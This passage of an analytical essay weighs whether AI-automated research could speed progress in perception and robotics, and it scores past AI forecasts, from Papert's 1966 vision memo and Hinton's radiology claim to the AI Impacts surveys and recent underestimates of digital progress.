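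Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR gives these answers little weight. In an earlier review of Anthropic's staff surveys, METR (2026) pointed to small samples, leading framing and the difficulty of judging one's own speed-up.

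Even an accurate figure of 12 would not make research 12 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that much more code need not mean much faster research, though some of his colleagues disagree. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor f and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/f)

Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project. Making coding 12 times as fast makes the whole project 1.85 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Making coding infinitely fast would only double the project's speed, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

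### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement has to make the next one arrive sooner. Doubling the pace once doesn't create such a loop. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, progress that used to take ten years would take five.

Whether automated research keeps speeding up AI progress depends on how much faster each doubling of AI capability makes research, and how much more research the next doubling takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, it arrives in 87% of the time, and progress keeps speeding up. If it takes 1.8 times as much, it arrives in 20% more time, and progress slows down even though AI is helping.

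METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would block progress in the next 12 months. This is the best available evidence for a loop. But METR changed its view of the obstacles several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the details.

The evidence against a loop is that people still do the essential parts. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Neither company has reported a research programme that runs without people. In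 another extrapolation from a short trend, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal figures to project that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would undermine longer timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026, but both are close enough that the argument could look different within a year.

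### From automated research to better senses

The weakest premise is that automated research would quickly close the remaining gaps. Coding and mathematics are unusually easy for machines to practise because they need hardly any sensory input, and a computer can check an answer in seconds by running a program or verifying a proof. Reinforcement learning needs that kind of fast, automatic feedback. Choosing a research direction doesn't provide it, since the result may take months and people may disagree about whether it was good.

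For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Supporters of the premise can reply that a research system doesn't need eyes to improve machine vision. It needs image files with known answers, a program to score the model and computing power for experiments. This approach looks suited to closing the gaps in sight and hearing, because better training seems to have produced Qwen's large gain on children's puzzles and might also fix some of the audio models' errors about volume.

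This reply is convincing for sight and hearing, except that someone still has to build tests that measure ordinary seeing. Without them, automated research may only produce models that are better at puzzles. But progress in both senses was already fast enough that models might match people on current tests during 2027, so automated research would bring those dates forward by months rather than decades.

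The premise matters most for robots, and the reply is weakest there. METR says that about 1,000 software runs should in theory take a day, although broken equipment and checking usually stretch an evaluation to a week or two. A robot that needs ten minutes for a chore can make 144 attempts a day if it works nonstop, so 1,000 attempts take a week, plus the time to put the room back in order after each one. A hundred robots could make those attempts in under two hours, so physical trials of ordinary chores are limited mainly by money.

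New hardware takes longer. If the gripper is too wide for a shirt sleeve, someone has to design another, order the parts, build it and collect new data with it. Finding out whether a robot finger survives a year of factory work can take most of a year even with accelerated wear tests, because software research can't speed up metal fatigue.

The formula for S gives a rough idea of the effect. Holson's comparison with self-driving cars implied about 15 years from the demonstrations of late 2025 to robots that people can buy for their homes. Suppose AI made the software part of that work ten times as fast and left the physical part alone:

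| Share of the work that is software | Overall speed-up | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 11.6 years | 2037 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 8.3 years | 2034 |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4.9 years | 2030 |

The shares are guesses, and there are reasons to think the software share is high. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded or failed at the same chores with the same grippers depending on their training, and V-JEPA 2 learned simple grasps from only 62 hours of robot data. Better algorithms might also reduce the number of physical trials by learning more from each one, or make simulation accurate enough to replace many of them. Anyone who expects human-level robots soon after automated research has to assume shares like those in the last row.

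But Holson's 15-year estimate was for useful home robots, not for robots as good with their hands as people. Skin-like touch sensors and durable jointed fingers probably depend more on materials and manufacturing, so they belong closer to the first row. Research on smell is also slow because it relies on people to describe each sample.

### Learning on the job

Another objection, which applies even to work that needs no senses, is that models lack what researchers call continual learning. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters once training ends. The model can use notes and earlier messages while it works, but it doesn't absorb what it learns into its general knowledge as a person does.

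Hassabis is the most prominent person to raise this problem, which he did in an April 2026 interview described by Tom's Guide. He also gives an early date for AGI, so he presumably expects researchers to solve it soon.

The problem affects how to read time horizons. METR compares agents with people who have just arrived at a task, such as new employees or freelancers. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from what they have learned on the job, such as which experiments failed last year and why. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore match a month of a newcomer's work and still be worth less than a colleague who has been there for five years.

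Written notes may be an adequate substitute in an office, where most of the relevant experience can be put into words, but they are less useful for physical skill. A person who moves to a new house learns within days, usually without noticing, how hard to pull the sticking drawer and how far the kitchen tap turns before it sprays. A robot could store that in a note only if it had first measured the right force, and it would then have to turn the note back into a movement.

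The usual reply is that automated researchers could solve continual learning too, but they would have to do the necessary research without it. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without continual learning, so it isn't essential for short pieces of research. Months-long projects, in which each experiment depends on lessons from earlier ones, will be a much better test of whether agents need it.

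## How earlier forecasts turned out

Sixty years of older forecasts about machine perception have now reached their target dates, though it is too early to check whether AI will automate its own research by 2028. The early forecasts were mostly far too optimistic. Recent forecasts about text, code and mathematics have mostly been too cautious, while robots and self-driving cars have usually arrived later than predicted.

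### A summer's work on vision

In a July 1966 memo called *The Summer Vision Project*, Seymour Papert of MIT asked a group of summer workers to build a large part of a visual system, with the job split so that each person could work independently. Their programs would divide a camera image into likely objects and background, describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects from a stored list.

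For July, Papert assigned the group simple scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

People often retell Papert's plan as an attempt to solve vision in one summer. That exaggerates what he asked for, but the group didn't finish even the work he did ask for. The July goal took about four years and was roughly met in 1970, when an MIT robot looked at a structure of plain blocks and built a copy. The August goal took more than 45 years, because programs could dependably name cups and tools in ordinary photographs only after 2012.

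Judging by Moravec's figures for vision programs, weak hardware was part of the reason. The plan also divided vision into separate steps, although the steps depend on each other. For example, it is easier to find the edge of a white cup on a white tablecloth if you already know that it is a cup.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, but said it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

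Radiologists are still in demand. American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His forecast looks better if it covers only reading images. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, and one radiologist instead of two read the low-risk ones. Compared with the usual double reading, this method found 29% more cancers and cut readings by 44%. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show that software alone would do better.

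Hinton was close to right about some narrow tasks but wrong about radiology as an occupation. Breast screening involves answering one question about millions of similar images, while a radiologist reading an emergency scan has to notice anything that might be wrong, then discuss it with other doctors.

### Promises of self-driving cars

Company executives made many dated promises about driving. These are some of the best known:

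| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | The developer that Ford backed, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still provided almost all of them |
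| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip that year |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

These promises are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises fail. But the size of the error varied a lot, since Brin was off by about three years, while Ford gave up.

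By 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. In 2025 its own researchers reported that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. That is better than human driving, but only on the roads Waymo has chosen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) thinks that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox now matter in the United States. He expects success to depend on how often people have to intervene, because a car that frequently needs remote help still has a labour cost.

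### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Brooks published a list of predictions with target dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, explains that he was reacting to hype, including fears that truck driving and all other manual jobs were about to disappear.

He predicted that each development would happen "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped for them by 2040. He expected the first laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, no earlier than 2026.

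In his eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. Although he is one of the best-known sceptics about robots, he still expected some things too soon.

However, Brooks scores his own predictions, and their format favours him. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date. He also gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell his confident predictions from his hesitant ones.

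Brooks has since added five predictions for the following ten years, including one each on self-driving cars, humanoid robots and language models. In a later post, he said he would discuss the new predictions every year until 2037 and return to the older ones as their dates came up.

### Ten tasks from the surveys

The AI Impacts surveys cover many more tasks and ask about digital and physical tasks in the same way. They ask when a task will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate survey from 2019, which asked when someone would achieve each task and announce it.

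In early 2023, a blog post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities and the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* each judged which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI had already done. For each task, the table gives the median year forecast for a 50% chance of AI doing it. The 2023 column is less exact because Grace and colleagues give most of that round's dates only in a chart, though they state which tasks were forecast to take more than ten years.

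| Task and standard | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | By 2033 | Yes, in 2021 |
| Recognise an object from one earlier picture, as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2029 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not by early 2023 |
| Turn a short video into a 3D scene and show it from a new angle | 2026 | Not asked | 2027 | By 2033 | Probably, by early 2023 |
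| Transcribe varied accents in noise, as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 | By 2033 | Probably, in 2022 |
| Read aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop worker | 2021 | 2029 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not shown |
| Build any Lego set from its instructions | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not shown |
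| Assemble an IKEA chair faster than the median person | Not asked | 2025 | Not asked | Not asked | Not shown |
| Drive better than the median person in a wide range of conditions | Not asked | 2029 | Not asked | Not asked | Only in limited areas |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 | Not shown |

The two "probably" entries reflect disagreement. Rethink Priorities counted both tasks as done, while Alexander marked them as done in one table and not done in another. For transcription, Rethink Priorities relied on OpenAI's Whisper, which came close to professional transcribers and so probably matched a typical person. That inference is reasonable, but it is not a test of the task as the survey described it.

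The verdicts from early 2023 are also old. Current multimodal models may well be able to recognise an object from a single picture, and synthetic speech has improved greatly. Folding laundry is easier to judge because the standard includes speed. Physical Intelligence compared π0.7's shirt-folding only with remote operators, not with a shop worker folding by hand.

Some of the change in the medians between surveys comes from changes in the questions. The Lego task allowed specialised robot hardware in 2019, which should make it easier, but specified ordinary hardware in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* also shows that each of the 2016 medians it lists came from only 10 to 26 researchers, although 352 took part in the survey. For laundry, the median answer from 14 researchers was a 50% chance after 5.5 years. Another 16 were asked for the chance after ten years, and their median was only 55%.

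### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability the forecaster assigned to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For example, a forecaster who gives transcription a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

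Rethink Priorities scored the 32 forecasts from 2016 at 0.21, using a cut-off about five and a half years after the survey. It did not estimate an exact probability for that date. Instead it rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which makes the score easy to reconstruct:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Happened | Total of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
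| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

The experts' score was 0.21 (6.80 divided by 32). It would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times as fast (0.29). Rethink Priorities concluded that the experts did fairly well.

That assessment is a little generous. Ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, and someone who had given every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that rate in advance. The experts did have some idea which tasks were easier, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average. Rethink Priorities tried one shuffle and got 0.31. But six of the 24 tasks in the lowest group were achieved, so the rounded probabilities there were too low, and this error cancelled out most of the benefit of knowing which tasks were easier.

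The result also depends on who judges whether a milestone has been met. *Forecasting AI Progress* required a clear public achievement and counted only two milestones as met by the start of 2022, when the forecasts implied about four. One of those two was beating professional testers at all Atari games, but more than a year later Rethink Priorities judged that this had not been done.

### A much worse second attempt

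Alexander also found the 2016 forecasts well balanced, with six tasks happening earlier than expected and six later. He changed his mind about the experts after checking the forecasts in the 2022 survey. Nine tasks had happened earlier than the median forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of the task happening so early.

Some of the nine tasks had been achieved before the survey. A poker program beat leading professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the experts predicted that this would happen in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That can't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. The experts had expected those tasks to take between four and ten years.

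Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by choosing a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten years for an achievement that seems moderately hard, whatever the current date is. In the six years between the surveys, the median task's expected date slipped by three years. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly because moderately hard tasks happened to take about five to ten years.

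This habit affects physical tasks too. The expected date for folding laundry moved from 2021 to 2027, so it remained about five years away.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Later forecasts repeat the 2022 pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

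| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
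| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though mathematicians are still checking the proof |

Todd's own forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table shows. He says he was wrong partly because he expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, although the score had doubled and would soon be substantial if it kept doubling.

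The *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers considered extreme, did well by comparison. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. He is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030 and he chose which forecasts to compare. But most of his examples rest on public numbers, and some count against him, such as his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

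The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported such scores in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores on that one question were 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. The institute's newer panel has also been too cautious. The institute reports that the public's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was three hours, which METR's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview passed in May.

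These comparisons are strong evidence that people underestimated how well AI would do on-screen tasks. None of them includes a robot, so they don't show how well the same people would forecast physical work.

### Are digital forecasts slow and physical ones fast?

A simple explanation is that forecasters predict digital progress later than it happens and physical progress sooner. Rethink Priorities drew part of this conclusion from the 2016 survey, finding that text and coding had advanced faster than forecast while robotics had advanced more slowly. The survey is a fair test of this idea because researchers from the same conferences answered questions about both kinds of progress in the same few months.

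| Task in the 2016 survey | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 10 years | 5 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 years | 6 years |
| Transcribe speech | 10 years | Probably 6 years |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| Win at professional poker | 3 years | 3 years |
| Beat the best *StarCraft* players from the screen | 5 years | More than 6 years |
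| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 4 years | More than 6 years |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 years | More than 10 years |
| Build any Lego set | 10 years | More than 10 years |

Language and speech fit the explanation well. The evidence from physical tasks is weaker than it looks, because only laundry is clearly behind its forecast. The ten-year forecast for Lego ran until mid-2026, so it may turn out to be nearly right.

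Forecasts for games were too early, even though games are entirely digital. Experts expected machines to win at *Angry Birds*, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, sooner than they would master almost any other task on the list. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that the task was feasible but no large company had tried hard to do it. The organisers of the annual *Angry Birds* contest disagreed and thought that current methods were poorly suited to the game.

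Older forecasts about digital tasks don't fit the pattern either. Papert's programs needed only image files, as does the software Hinton had in mind. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. Before deep learning, people were too optimistic about almost every kind of AI.

There are exceptions on the physical side too, such as Holson's household challenges, most of which robots completed sooner than he had expected.

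Todd finds that AI leaders' forecasts were at most about a year too early, while several promises about self-driving cars missed by five years or more. The forecasters' motives can't explain the difference, because executives of both car and AI companies had investors to impress. Something about driving itself must have made its automation harder to predict.

One likely difference is the standard for success. A model gets credit for a mathematical proof even if it fails at the next ten, and a person can discard the failures, but a driverless car has to handle nearly every journey, including situations its developers didn't anticipate. This difference also explains why radiology software did well at a single question long before anyone could trust it with the whole job. Physical tasks usually have the stricter standard because mistakes break things or hurt people, which may be why these tasks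 seem to form a separate group.

This explanation comes from a handful of cases, and I would be wrong to treat it as a law.
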